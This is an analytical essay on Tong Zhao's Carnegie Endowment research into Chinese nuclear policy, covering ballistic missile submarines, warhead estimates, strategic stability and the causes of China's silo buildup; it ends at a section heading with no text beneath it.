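# Tong Zhao's Carnegie work on China's nuclear policy, strategic stability and AI

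## Tong Zhao's position and the nuclear terms his work uses

Tong Zhao is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. He studies how Chinese leaders and experts think about nuclear weapons, and how China and the United States might reduce the danger of nuclear war between them. His main works on the subject are *Tides of Change* (2018), a study of China's ballistic missile submarines, *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), and *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), a set of proposals for managing the nuclear relationship.

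Zhao trained first as a physicist. He took a bachelor's degree in physics and a master's in international relations at Tsinghua University in Beijing, then a doctorate in science, technology and international affairs at the Georgia Institute of Technology, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Tong Zhao* page. He also worked for the foreign affairs office of Beijing's city government and held a nuclear security fellowship at Harvard. He wrote the submarine study at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy in Beijing. In February 2022 he was still working from that city, according to NSI's *Tong Zhao Biography* (2022), a profile from an American research firm. He has since moved to Washington, where he belongs both to Carnegie's Nuclear Policy Program and to Carnegie China, its East Asia-based research centre on contemporary China. His work there extends to civilian nuclear power: in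 October 2026 he published *Can China Turn Its Small Modular Reactor Ambitions into Commercial Reality?*

His change of city matters a little when reading his work, because he wrote the 2018 study as part of the Beijing expert community, and much of the 2024 report describes how that community lost its access.

### Evidence from a closed system

The Chinese government does not publish a warhead total and rarely explains its nuclear programmes. The texts Zhao relies on most are military, above all editions of the *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook written by scholars at China's military academies. He also compares the wording of leaders' speeches and party documents, and follows state media such as the Xinhua news agency and the *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). He talks privately with Chinese nuclear experts, whom he does not name.

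Zhao takes one word added to an official phrase as a sign of growing urgency among China's top leaders. In autumn 2020 the Communist Party's proposal for its next five-year plan called for a "high-level strategic deterrent", and the formal plan of early 2021 kept the phrase. In March 2021 China's leader, Xi Jinping, told military delegates to "accelerate" its construction. Zhao's reading seems reasonable in a system where officials repeat the leader's formulas so closely. But Xi's use of the word doesn't show how many missiles he wanted, by when, or what threat he had in mind.

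For Xi's early internal remarks on nuclear weapons, Zhao relies partly on a second-hand account published in 2014 by Sun Mingfu, a professor at the missile force's command college. Zhao leaves open whether one important passage reports Xi's view or Sun's own. Military slogans are even harder to interpret. Since about 2017, China's missile force has talked of fighting and winning wars, which could reflect a new doctrine for nuclear battle or officers showing loyalty to a leader who wants every branch ready for combat. Zhao considers both readings and thinks it premature to conclude that China has adopted a nuclear warfighting doctrine. He also warns foreign analysts against assuming that Chinese nuclear policy is coherent, which limits what they can conclude from even an authoritative text.

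The private conversations are the hardest part of Zhao's evidence for outsiders to check. Zhao himself says that secrecy rules have cut many experts off from internal debate. Many learned that China was building large fields of missile silos only when foreign researchers revealed them, and many general security scholars dismissed the news as Western disinformation. Zhao treats the nuclear experts' surprise as one sign that military calculations alone did not drive the buildup. Their surprise is good evidence that the leadership did not consult them, but much weaker evidence that it had no military reason, since they would not have heard that reason. Hui Zhang, who also works from Chinese-language sources, explains the buildup in more military terms in *China's Nuclear Buildup* (2026).

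### The basic terms

A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with devastating force. Suppose a country expects to lose 90 of its 100 missiles in a surprise attack, and expects enemy interceptors to stop half of the remaining ten. It has a second-strike capability if the five that arrive would do unbearable damage. The size of the stockpile alone is a poor measure of this capability, because more accurate enemy weapons or better missile defences can reduce the five to two even if the country starts with the same 100 missiles.

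*Mutual vulnerability* is a relationship in which each side can retaliate against the other even after being struck first. The United States and China would be mutually vulnerable if China could still destroy Los Angeles after losing Shanghai, and the United States could still destroy Shanghai after losing Los Angeles. Zhao writes that China has sought this relationship with the United States for decades. It can exist without either government acknowledging it, but Chinese experts have wanted acknowledgment as well.

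*No first use* (NFU) is China's declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first under any conditions. Under this policy, a Chinese government losing a conventional war over Taiwan would have to accept defeat rather than fire a nuclear missile to prevent it. Zhang notes that Beijing repeated the pledge in a November 2025 arms control white paper. The United States keeps the option of first use in extreme circumstances. NFU makes a second-strike capability more important to China, because retaliation is the only nuclear threat the policy allows. Inspections cannot confirm NFU because it is a promise about future conduct.

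According to the US Department of Defense's annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China is working towards *launch on warning*, which means firing back after sensors detect incoming missiles but before they land. Chinese satellites can reportedly spot a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. This posture depends on *nuclear command, control and communications* (NC3), the people, sensors, networks and procedures by which leaders receive warning and order or withhold nuclear use. Launching on a correct warning would arguably respect China's no-first-use (NFU) promise, but launching on a false one would be first use, whatever Beijing intended.

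*Crisis stability* exists when neither side has reason to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis and incidents are unlikely to escalate. If an American and a Chinese warship collided in the South China Sea, for example, both presidents could wait a day for the facts because neither would fear losing the ability to retaliate in the meantime. *Arms race stability* exists when neither side has reason to enlarge its nuclear forces or the conventional forces that support them. The two countries would have this kind of stability if, for example, the United States added missile interceptors and China built no extra missiles in response because it was confident that enough of its existing ones would get through.

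Zhao explained in 2018 that, in theory, a nuclear force that can survive an attack helps both crisis stability and arms race stability. In practice, a step that helps one can hurt the other. A government that builds more missiles to be sure it can retaliate may feel calmer in a crisis, while its rival sees the new missiles and starts building more too.

### Two meanings of "strategic stability"

Western writers usually use "strategic stability" to cover both crisis stability and arms race stability. Zhao did the same in 2018, though he pointed out that the traditional Chinese term was much broader and referred to a general balance between countries in security, military power, alliances and economic strength. He also saw Chinese experts becoming familiar with the Western usage and applying it in their own research.

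In the 2024 report, Zhao says that China's political leaders have never accepted the Western definition of "strategic stability." They use the term for the health of the whole U.S.-China relationship, which they judge chiefly by whether Washington accepts the legitimacy of China's political system, coexists peacefully with China and respects what Beijing calls its core interests. In his lecture slides *Chinese Nuclear Policy*, Zhao says this broad meaning includes an end to conventional military coercion, a more conciliatory American approach on Taiwan and on economic pressure, and greater security for the Chinese regime.

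The difference has practical consequences. After President Joe Biden and Xi held a virtual summit in November 2021, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said they had agreed to begin moving forward a discussion on strategic stability. An American arms control official would take that to mean talks about missiles and warning systems. Nearly three years later, Zhao found little progress, and Chinese officials were saying more and more clearly that the political relationship had to stabilize first. Clearer terms might have exposed this disagreement sooner, though they would not have resolved it.

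Zhao therefore replaced the term with two others in 2024. He uses *nuclear stability* for crisis stability and arms race stability together, and *political stability* for what Chinese leaders mean by the old term, a sound overall relationship in which Washington accepts China's political system and core interests. The second label is slightly awkward because it usually suggests calm inside one country. But separating the two lets him ask whether a state can use nuclear weapons to obtain political stability and how the attempt affects nuclear stability, which the single term obscures.

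The old ambiguity returned in May 2026, when Xi and President Donald Trump met in Beijing and agreed to advance a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", as China-US Focus reported. They used the phrase again in September, when Xi visited the United States. In a column for Xinhua, *Strategic stability, a new framework for China-U.S. relations* (2026), Lyazid Benhami explained it as a way of managing differences between two countries that continue to compete for economic, technological and strategic influence. In late October, Swaine and Anderson (2026), in *From Zero-Sum Competition to Constructive Strategic Stability*, were still asking what the phrase meant and what the two governments would have to do about it. In Zhao's terms, it sounds like political stability, since the wording doesn't commit either side to limit its warheads or change how it operates its missiles.

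### How many warheads China has

China kept about 200 nuclear weapons for decades, according to Zhao's lecture slides. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated the stockpile in the low 200s and expected it to double within ten years. By its later counts, the stockpile doubled in about two years. In its 2023 report, the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 500 operational warheads, a hundred more than the year before, according to Defense Daily's *China's Nuclear Warhead Buildup Exceeding Previous Projections, New DoD Report Says*. In its next report, it estimated more than 600 as of mid-2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The 2024 DOD China Military Power Report*.

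In its latest report, from December 2025, the US Department of Defense says that China's stockpile stayed in the low 600s through 2024 and that production had slowed, but it still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

Independent researchers estimate nearly the same current total. In July 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimated about 600 warheads, with more in production. Their table in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) assigns 601 to existing forces (509 on land-based missiles, 72 on submarines and 20 for bombers) and adds 19 for systems about to enter service, for a total of 620. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) also gave 620 in June, according to *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends* (Choi, 2026). Kristensen and Korda also work on SIPRI's estimates, so the match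 is weaker confirmation than it appears.

Estimates of the arsenal's past size differ more. Zhang counts about 290 warheads in 2019, while the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 is in the low 200s. The arsenal has slightly more than doubled from Zhang's baseline but roughly tripled from the Pentagon's, so a growth rate is unclear unless its baseline is given.

Dates also cause some confusion, since a Pentagon report published at the end of 2025 describes 2024. The word "operational" is confusing too, because China is thought to store most of its warheads separately from the missiles that would carry them. Kristensen and colleagues guess, with considerable uncertainty, that about 34 were mounted on missiles in January 2026.

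The largest source of doubt is that outsiders can count launchers far more easily than warheads. To estimate the number of warheads, they have to assume how many silos hold missiles, how many warheads each missile carries, and how many launchers have a nuclear mission, since some missiles can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. The table takes four entries from the Bulletin's estimate. The last column is calculated from those entries and is not part of the estimate.

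| Missile | Launchers | Warheads counted | Assumption behind the count | Result of a different assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-31B, in silos | 320 | 150 | China has made about half the warheads it will assign to them | 320, with one per silo |
| DF-26, mobile, regional range | 300 | 100 | A third of the launchers have a nuclear role | 150, if half do |
| DF-41, mobile, intercontinental | 28 | 84 | Three warheads per missile | 28, with one each |
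| DF-5B, in silos | 12 | 60 | Five warheads per missile | 12, with one each |

Taking both high alternatives would raise the total from 620 to 840, and taking both low ones would cut it to 516. Those extremes are less likely than the middle, and the Pentagon's similar figure is some reason to trust the middle. But two published estimates may differ by 50 warheads only because of different guesses about the DF-26.

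The same caution applies to the forecasts. Zhao's slides list the Pentagon's projections as 700 warheads in 2027, 1,000 in 2030 and 1,500 by 2035. Starting from 620 in mid-2026, China would have to add 380 warheads, or about 85 a year, to reach 1,000 by the end of 2030. That is slightly below the roughly 100 a year that the Pentagon reported between 2022 and 2024, but production would probably have to pick up after the slowdown. Putting one warhead in each silo that the Bulletin's estimate leaves without one would account for up to 170 of the 380.

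## 2018: the study of China's ballistic missile submarines

An *SSBN* is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries ballistic missiles with nuclear warheads. China's leaders decided to develop one in 1958, six years before the country's first nuclear test, but their first boat never went on patrol. Its successor, the Type 094, began patrols in about 2015, and China had four when Zhao published *Tides of Change* in 2018. Beijing built these submarines to make sure it could retaliate, but Zhao argues that they could make crises more dangerous and arms races worse, because of the steps China must take to protect them and other navies' efforts to find them.

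### Why China wanted missiles at sea

Admiral Liu Huaqing, who shaped the modern Chinese navy, expected a large nuclear first strike to destroy more than 90 percent of China's land-based missiles. In 2011, other Chinese naval experts estimated that 5–10 percent of land-based and airborne weapons would survive, compared with up to 90 percent of weapons at sea.

In 2018 China had about 52 land-based launchers that could reach the continental United States, and 48 missile tubes on its four submarines. At the 2011 rates, three to five of the land-based missiles and about 43 of the submarine missiles would survive an attack. But the 90 percent survival rate for submarine missiles makes sense only for submarines already hidden at sea. If three of the four were in port and the attacker destroyed them, about 11 submarine missiles would be left. That is still at least twice the number that would survive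 on land, so the Chinese argument holds, but by a much smaller margin.

Zhao points out that naval experts have an interest in promoting naval weapons, and he suspects they may overstate the danger to land-based missiles. He still takes the estimates seriously because Chinese experts well outside the navy also worried about American missile defences, precision weapons and surveillance satellites. Submarines offered a second advantage because they could fire from the South Pacific along paths that American missile defence radars did not then cover.

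Some foreign analysts suspected that China had other motives, such as threatening India or luring American submarines away from protecting aircraft carriers. Zhao found that Chinese policy writing rarely showed interest in threatening India, and he found no evidence there of the aim to lure American submarines away. He gave more weight to China's wish to match other nuclear powers, a theme he developed much further in 2024.

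### A noisy boat with a short-range missile

A submarine survives mainly by being quiet, and the Type 094 is not very quiet. In 2009 the US Office of Naval Intelligence judged it noisier than the Delta III, a Soviet design from the 1970s. Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Renmin University in Beijing, estimated from open sources that its low-frequency noise was well above that of the later Delta IV, which is noisier than American SSBNs. Zhao thinks even Wu's estimate may make the submarine seem harder to detect than it is. Wu assumed the background noise of the shallow northern South China Sea, but the deep ocean is quieter, so an enemy there would hear the same submarine from farther away. Wu also assumed a speed of 4–8 knots. Some Chinese experts say SSBNs patrol at 15–16 knots, fast enough for the propeller to create collapsing bubbles that add a lot of noise.

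The JL-2 missile made this worse. Its range is about 7,200 kilometres, enough to reach Guam or Hawaii from Chinese coastal waters but not the continental United States. A Type 094 could therefore either stay near home, where it was safer, or go out into the Pacific, where its missiles could reach the American mainland.

Open-ocean patrols would let China launch missiles from unpredictable locations without tying up a fleet of escorts. But to reach the open ocean, a submarine has to pass through straits between Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines, where the United States and its partners listen closely. In January 2018, Japan reportedly detected a submerged Chinese attack submarine that may be about as noisy as the Type 094.

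The alternative is a *bastion*, a stretch of coastal water where friendly forces protect patrolling SSBNs. The Soviet Union used bastions late in the Cold War. The South China Sea has some advantages as a bastion. Much of it is deep enough, layers of different temperature and salinity distort sound, merchant ships add noise, and China has a large submarine base on Hainan Island. Communication and resupply are also easier close to home.

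The Soviet bastions lay in remote waters such as the Sea of Okhotsk, whereas about a third of the world's shipping crosses the South China Sea. In a war, American attack submarines would go there to protect sea lanes even without orders to look for SSBNs, and the noise that hides Chinese submarines would also hide the American ones. China would also have to make the area safe for its own boats, which is much harder than making it dangerous for enemy ships. Zhao still considered a bastion the best short-term choice. With the JL-2 missile, though, China would still have to send its submarines out through the straits in a serious crisis, when the other side would be watching most carefully.

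### How many submarines it takes to track one

An *SSN* is a nuclear-powered attack submarine, used among other things to hunt other submarines. *Strategic anti-submarine warfare* means deliberately finding, trailing and, if necessary, sinking an adversary's SSBNs. Zhao asks whether the United States has enough SSNs to do this to China's SSBNs.

Zhao starts with the number of Chinese SSBNs at sea. Most experts expected a fleet of fewer than ten boats, with one to three constantly on patrol. Drawing on the Cold War, some American experts assume that the United States needs five attack submarines (SSNs) to track each SSBN on patrol, because the others will be in transit, in training or under repair. On that assumption, tracking one to three SSBNs would take 5–15 SSNs. From 2006 to 2016 the US Navy aimed for a fleet of 48 SSNs, then raised its goal to 66.

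| Chinese SSBNs at sea | US SSNs needed | Share of a 48-boat fleet | Share of a 66-boat fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 2 | 10 | 21% | 15% |
| 3 | 15 | 31% | 23% |

The ratio of five SSNs to each SSBN is the least certain part. Zhao compares it with the 1980s, when the Soviet Union kept 6–12 SSBNs at sea and the United States, which had about 100 SSNs in all, more or less shadowed them. Five per SSBN would have required 30–60 SSNs, which is plausible, but nobody outside the navy knows how many did this work. The ratio also assumes that an SSN detects its target when the target leaves port or soon after. But Owen Cote, an American expert on submarine warfare, describes several occasions when the whole US Navy had to deploy to find and follow a single Soviet boat.

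Other assumptions could lower the number. Aircraft, surface ships and seabed sensors can do some of the work, and the navy could assign extra SSNs only in a crisis, though their crews would be less practised. The number of Chinese boats at sea is also uncertain. In the study, Zhao says that a fleet of eight SSBNs might keep two to four at sea. In *China Wants More Nuclear-Armed Submarines. Should Everyone Be Worried?* (2018), a question-and-answer piece from the same autumn, he assumes that it takes four boats to keep one deployable, so eight would keep only two at sea.

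The calculation shows that tracking would tie up SSNs that the U.S. Navy also needs to protect carriers and gather intelligence, but not that tracking is impossible. The projections Zhao used showed the SSN fleet falling below 48 between 2025 and 2031. Neither China nor the United States could be sure whether China's submarines would escape detection, and Zhao expects that doubt to push both countries to build more.

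### How many ships it takes to escort one

The second calculation is of how many surface ships China would need to escort its SSBNs safely into the Pacific. Some Chinese analysts suggested keeping two flotillas ready, one near the Okinawa Trough, west of Japan's southern islands, and one beyond the island chain. Each would need at least four destroyers or frigates, so at least eight ships must be available at once. If only a third of such ships can be on active patrol at any time, China needs at least 24. In 2018 the Pentagon counted 28 Chinese destroyers and 51 frigates, so escorting the SSBNs would take at least 30 percent of the 79 ships.

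This estimate is much weaker than the first. Zhao took it from a 2015 programme on Hunan television and presents it as speculation by Chinese analysts. The one-third rule describes routine operations, and a navy preparing for a crisis might get half its ships to sea, which would cut the requirement to 16. But the estimate leaves out any forces needed to protect the escorts. An enemy that saw eight warships gathering near the straits would also know roughly where to listen for submarines. The calculation is useful mainly because it shows that a small nuclear force can require many conventional ships, which China's neighbours may see as preparation for dominating the region.

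### How a crisis could get out of hand

China traditionally kept its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime. American, Russian, British and French SSBNs carry nuclear-armed missiles on patrol, and in 2018 it was unclear whether Chinese SSBNs did the same. Loading warheads in peacetime avoids having to load them during a crisis, when an enemy might mistake the work for preparation to strike. But it puts live warheads at sea, where accidents can happen, and could make other countries fear a surprise attack.

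The leadership must also decide what a crew may do if it loses contact. An American crew cannot launch without a code that opens the safe holding the launch keys. A British captain can act on a letter the prime minister wrote in advance if prescribed tests convince the captain that the United Kingdom has been destroyed. If Beijing doubted that it could stay in contact with its submarines, it might give crews some authority of their own, which would raise the risk of an unauthorized launch. Zhao sees little reason for haste if the missiles are aimed at cities, because cities don't move and the crew can wait for contact to return. The decision is harder if the submarine is also under attack.

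China's attack submarines (SSNs) may share a communications system with its ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs). If the United States destroyed a shared radio station in a conventional war to cut off the SSNs, Beijing could conclude that Washington was trying to disable its nuclear force. Zhao thinks such sharing is probable, but his evidence includes private conversations with former American officials, and he says there is no definitive proof. SSNs and SSBNs also use the same base on Hainan, so China could mistake an American submarine trailing an SSN for one tracking an SSBN.

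This puts pressure on China's no-first-use pledge. If an American torpedo sank a Chinese SSBN, China would lose nuclear weapons to a conventional attack, and the pledge would rule out a nuclear response. Zhao says Beijing knows that the pledge may encourage other navies to hunt its submarines. But if China loosened it, those navies would have even more reason to find the submarines early.

Zhao is not entirely consistent about whether a sea-based force raises the risk of nuclear use. According to the study's summary, such a force will not make China more inclined to use nuclear weapons in a crisis. In the question-and-answer piece, however, Zhao writes that China might use its weapons if it mistakenly believed it was about to lose them. These statements are compatible only if he means that Beijing would not plan to use nuclear weapons first but could be frightened into doing so.

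Uncrewed undersea vehicles make intentions even harder to read. A 2004 US Navy plan included using them to monitor submarines leaving port, presumably so that American forces could trail the submarines and, if necessary, destroy them. In 2009 Robert Button and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used China's Jianggezhuang base as an example. They concluded that a vehicle moving at half a knot and able to detect a submarine about 230 metres away could form an effective barrier outside the port.

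Twenty-one Pacific countries adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea in 2014. It tells ships to keep a safe distance and signal by sound, light, flag or radio. A small underwater drone designed to be quiet and get close can't easily do either, and the code doesn't apply underwater. A Chinese commander who finds a drone near an SSBN can leave it there, seize it or destroy it. Zhao argues that seizing or destroying it could look like aggression to Washington, even if the commander only wanted to protect the submarine. In December 2016, a Chinese naval ship seized an American underwater drone in the South China Sea over the protests of the US ship operating it.

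In Zhao's view, these machines could help an SSBN as well as the forces hunting it. The submarine could send out its own to listen for enemies, or use them as decoys that imitate its sound, although a large group of them might give away its position.

### Should the United States hunt these submarines?

James Fanell, a former intelligence director for the US Pacific Fleet, told Congress in 2018 that the navy should follow every Chinese ballistic missile submarine (SSBN) on patrol closely enough to sink it if it tried to launch. Other American analysts add that interceptors may fail to stop a missile in flight, so the safest time to destroy it is before launch. A few also hope that threatening SSBNs would force China to use its attack submarines as guards, leaving fewer to attack American ships. Allies also worry that Washington may hesitate to defend them once China can reliably hit American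 cities.

Fanell's argument is strongest in the case he describes, where a Chinese submarine is preparing to fire and sinking it could save a city. But the US Navy would have to be trailing the submarine already, and Beijing cannot tell whether the American submarine following it would fire only in response or is about to fire first. Zhao thinks the danger of escalation outweighs the benefit. He also objects to letting the navy decide out of habit whether to trail Chinese SSBNs, since its crews trained for decades to trail Soviet ones.

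Zhao wants American political leaders to decide against strategic anti-submarine warfare and say so, publicly if possible and privately if not. As a fallback, they could acknowledge that China's sea-based weapons contribute to stability. They could also avoid sending large anti-submarine forces into the South China Sea when no carrier or other valuable ship there needs protection. China can see whether a carrier is present, so this restraint is more useful than a general promise about what submarines do out of sight.

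Zhao recommends that China keep a small fleet. He thought the four or five boats it had reportedly built were enough for deterrence, especially without continuous patrols. He suggests that China could train spare crews and keep its shipyards ready in case it needed more submarines. He also recommends keeping conventional missiles off the submarines and giving them at least one communications system of their own. Zhao asks Beijing to explain what determines how many submarines it needs, so that other countries can judge whether the programme has a limit, but he doesn't ask it to publish exact numbers.

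One weakness of Zhao's patrol advice is that if most SSBNs stay in port, China must send them out when a crisis starts, which the United States could mistake for preparation to attack. To address this, Zhao suggests irregular peacetime patrols, so that no departure stands out, and concealment, including the reported tunnels at the Hainan base. This might work, but it relies on secrecy when American surveillance would be most intense, and it fits poorly with his call for more openness.

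### What has changed since 2018

The largest technical change is the move from the JL-2 missile to the longer-range JL-3. In November 2022 the commander of the US Pacific Fleet said that China had replaced all its deployed JL-2s. The Pentagon's 2024 report still described the replacement as under way, and according to an estimate in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, it was complete by mid-2026. The JL-3 may be able to reach the US east coast from Chinese coastal waters, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group.

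If so, the escort calculation matters much less, because an SSBN no longer has to leave home waters to threaten the American mainland. A dangerous passage through the straits also becomes less likely, but the bastion becomes more important. American forces that want to track these submarines can no longer wait at the straits and have to operate closer to Chinese bases, where Zhao expected the worst encounters. Chinascope, a website that follows Chinese affairs, reports that patrols remain largely confined to the South China Sea, which fits his short-term forecast.

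On 6 July 2026 a Chinese SSBN fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific. The navy called it routine annual training and said it had notified relevant countries, according to Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026). But several countries in the region condemned the launch, as Hill (2026) reported in *China test launches strategic SLBM*. The South China Morning Post's *Nuclear-powered Chinese submarine fires test missile in the Pacific* (2026) described it as the first known Chinese missile test from a submarine since 1982. That seems wrong, since Zhao mentions a crew that reportedly won an award for test-launching a JL-2 in about 2013.

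Analysts also disagree about which missile it was. Kristensen and colleagues believe it was a JL-2 that flew more than 7,200 kilometres, the first time the type had reached its maximum range in a test. Guo and Liang (2026) report in *PLA Navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* that Zhang Junshe, a Chinese military commentator, thought it was the type China had paraded in September 2025, with a range probably above 8,000 kilometres. Weitz, writing for the Hudson Institute, says the launch signalled that China could strike the continental United States from protected home waters, but a flight of just over 7,000 kilometres cannot show that by itself. If the missile was a JL-2, the test reveals almost nothing about the JL-3. A JL-2 would be an odd choice, though, for a navy that has already replaced it, unless the crew was using up old stock.

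The fleet has grown about as Zhao expected. He cited forecasts of five to eight Type 094s, and most estimates now put the fleet at six, though Militarnyi's *China Now Ranks Second in the World* counts at least nine. The Pentagon has described patrols since 2021 as "near-continuous", but satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed six boats in port, and Defence24, a Polish defence news site, takes these to be the whole fleet. If that is right, China had no ballistic missile submarines at sea that day, and its patrols may be closer to the intermittent ones Zhao recommended than the Pentagon's description suggests.

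The next class, the Type 096, is behind the forecast Zhao used, which had construction starting by the early 2020s. Militarnyi says the first is being built, Defence24 says outsiders cannot tell how far along it is, and Chinascope expects production to begin before 2030. A much quieter boat would weaken Zhao's case for the bastion and suggest that the five-to-one tracking ratio is too low. His judgement that China's SSBNs depend on protection still applies to the Type 094.

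Zhao's arguments about crises have held up better than those about missile range, because shared communications, mistaken identity and silent drones cause the same problems whichever missile the submarine carries. China has not loosened its no-first-use pledge under the pressure he described.

The study was least successful in anticipating where the arms race would come from. Zhao thought that survivable submarines would reduce China's reasons to enlarge its arsenal, and in the question-and-answer piece he wrote that a significant increase in numbers was not China's main goal. China then built hundreds of missile silos on land instead of showing the restraint he had hoped for. His reasoning could still be right, since Beijing may never have considered its submarines safe enough to rely on. According to remarks collected by Schneider (2026) in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear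 Weapons Capabilities*, American officials began exploring larger deployments in 2024 in response to the combined growth of the Russian, Chinese and North Korean arsenals.

The silos also weaken the American case for hunting SSBNs. In 2018, submarines carried 48 percent of the Chinese missile launchers that could potentially strike the continental United States. In the 2026 estimate, they account for 72 of about 600 warheads, so most of China's nuclear force would remain even if the US Navy sank every submarine.

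## 2019–2024: from technical to political explanations of China's buildup

In 2019 and 2020, Zhao explained China's nuclear programme mainly as a reaction to American weapons. In *What the United States Can do to Stabilize its Nuclear Relationship* (2019), he called the United States the most important outside influence on Chinese nuclear policy and warned of a worsening cycle of action and reaction. By 2024 he had concluded that changes inside China mattered more than any particular military threat. His doubts about the technical explanation began in his report on missile defence.

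### The missile defence report

Zhao (2020), in *Narrowing the U.S.-China Gap on Missile Defense*, described the usual Chinese worry that accurate American nuclear and conventional weapons, helped by better surveillance, might destroy most of China's missiles on the ground, and that interceptors in Alaska and California might then stop the few that survived. Washington says it built these interceptors against North Korea and Iran, but Beijing doesn't believe this will remain their only purpose.

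Zhao thought the worry was genuine but the analysis behind it was thin. Chinese experts mostly discussed one case, a massive American nuclear attack followed by all-out Chinese retaliation. Zhao set out four cases, and the table uses invented numbers to show how they differ. China starts with 100 long-range missiles. A large American attack destroys 80 of them, and a limited one destroys five. The United States has 40 interceptors, fires at least four at each incoming missile and always destroys it, so it can stop up to ten.

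| American attack | Chinese response | Missiles China fires | Missiles that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | All-out | 20 | 10 |
| Large | Limited | 5 | 0 |
| Limited | All-out | 95 | 85 |
| Limited | Limited | 5 | 0 |

Missile defence is most effective against a small, controlled nuclear response, which is the kind most likely to keep a nuclear war limited. Zhao feared that it could therefore push China towards firing its whole nuclear arsenal. He saw a similar problem in East Asia, where China had more than 1,000 conventional missiles but dozens of nuclear-capable ones, so defences that could stop a large conventional attack could also stop a small nuclear one.

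Zhao had more trouble explaining why China felt so insecure. In the mid-1980s China had about 240 nuclear weapons against more than 23,000 American ones, or one for every 96, and its leaders thought this was enough. By 2020 it had about 320 against 3,800, or one for every 12, and the number of its missiles that could reach the United States had grown from about 20 to 116. Yet Chinese experts sounded no more confident. Zhao suggested several reasons besides American technology, including great-power prestige, a larger budget, worse relations with Washington and military planners who wanted more options, but he could not say how much each one mattered. He also asked how much would change if the United States fully addressed China's complaints about missile defence.

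Zhao also noticed that China could justify almost any new nuclear weapon as an answer to missile defence, which let the armed services and the arms industry promote their own projects. He warned that without a clear standard, the programme could easily become unconstrained, but he did not foresee how soon this would happen. When the US Defense Intelligence Agency predicted that China's stockpile would at least double within a decade, he called the forecast significant but noted that the agency had often overestimated China's nuclear growth.

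Zhao's advice in 2020 was largely technical. He wanted China to explain how it calculates a sufficient force, and the United States to study whether it could separate defences against North Korea from those that affect China. He also proposed joint research and an understanding between the two countries on no first use.

### Three fields of silos

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft for launching a missile. In the summer of 2021, when China had about 20 silos for intercontinental missiles, foreign researchers found three large new silo fields on satellite images. Kristensen and Korda (2021) counted about 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 40 at Ordos. Workers had started on the Yumen field in March 2020, three months before Zhao published his missile defence report. Zhang now estimates that the three fields have about 320 silos in total.

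Kristensen and Korda listed eight possible motives, including surviving a first strike, getting past missile defences, launching faster and gaining prestige, and thought China probably had several of them. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* mentions that China might also have planned a shell game, moving a few missiles among many silos so that an attacker would have to destroy every silo. Kristensen and Korda asked why China would need more than one field for this.

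Zhao (2021) published *What's Driving China's Nuclear Buildup?* on 5 August, before researchers disclosed the third field. He argued that Chinese leaders had long known about the technical weaknesses of their force but had put other priorities first. He thought they now believed that the West was trying to contain China and would stop only when China's strength was beyond doubt. He pointed to Hu Xijin, the editor of a large state-owned tabloid, who argued that a much larger arsenal would make rivals respect China. Zhao also noted that China had bought more submarines of an existing model instead of waiting for a better one, which suggested a new interest in quantity.

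In this version, the technical problem is still real, and politics explains why leaders finally decided to spend heavily on solving it. In 2024 Zhao went further.

### Four arguments against a mainly technical cause

In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao accepts that American weapons have shaped Chinese thinking for decades, but he doubts that they are the main cause of the buildup. He first argues that the growth is out of proportion to American changes, which were gradual and fairly predictable. China did not greatly expand its arsenal after President Ronald Reagan announced a large missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Even if China had conceived the present programmes after 2002, that would not explain why it needed to build three silo fields at once.

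The 1983 comparison is weaker than it looks, because Zhang describes the United States then as a quasi-ally of China. The 2002 comparison is better, but China was much poorer in 2002, and Zhao had suggested in 2020 that leaders of a richer China might simply want more certainty.

Second, Zhao argues that silos are a poor answer to missile defence. China could have spent the money on manoeuvrable missiles, better decoys or missiles that could approach from directions American radars cover badly. Russia, which also worries about missile defence, developed unusual delivery systems instead of hundreds of new silos, although a treaty limited its numbers and it already had a large arsenal.

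Zhao grants that having many silos helps against a disarming first strike. An attacker who aimed two warheads at each of 320 silos would need 640 warheads, or 41 percent of the 1,550 that the New START treaty allowed the United States in 2021. This argument counts against missile defence as the main cause of the buildup, but it does little to rule out fear of a first strike.

The third argument is that China's own nuclear experts did not expect the buildup. Shortly before the discovery, senior experts, including some in the military, still argued that the existing deterrent was largely credible and needed only modest improvements. But elsewhere in the report, Zhao describes limited internal debates about expanding the silo force, in which some senior civilians objected and the military view prevailed. So at least a few experts knew the idea was under discussion, and the military presumably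 had arguments for it.

Zhao's last argument is that if American weapons were the main cause of the buildup, Beijing had every reason to say so and put pressure on Washington. Instead, the government said nothing, and state media dismissed the silos as windmills. Officials later said that China was modernizing its arsenal for "reliability and safety reasons".

This is the weakest of the four. A government that feared an attack would also have reason to hide unfinished silos. Denial also fits poorly with Zhao's theory, since an arsenal meant to impress Washington should be visible. He answers that Beijing wanted to buy time and avoid criticism, and expected American satellites to find the silos anyway. That is plausible, but it means the denial fits either explanation.

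### How Xi's expectations led to a larger arsenal

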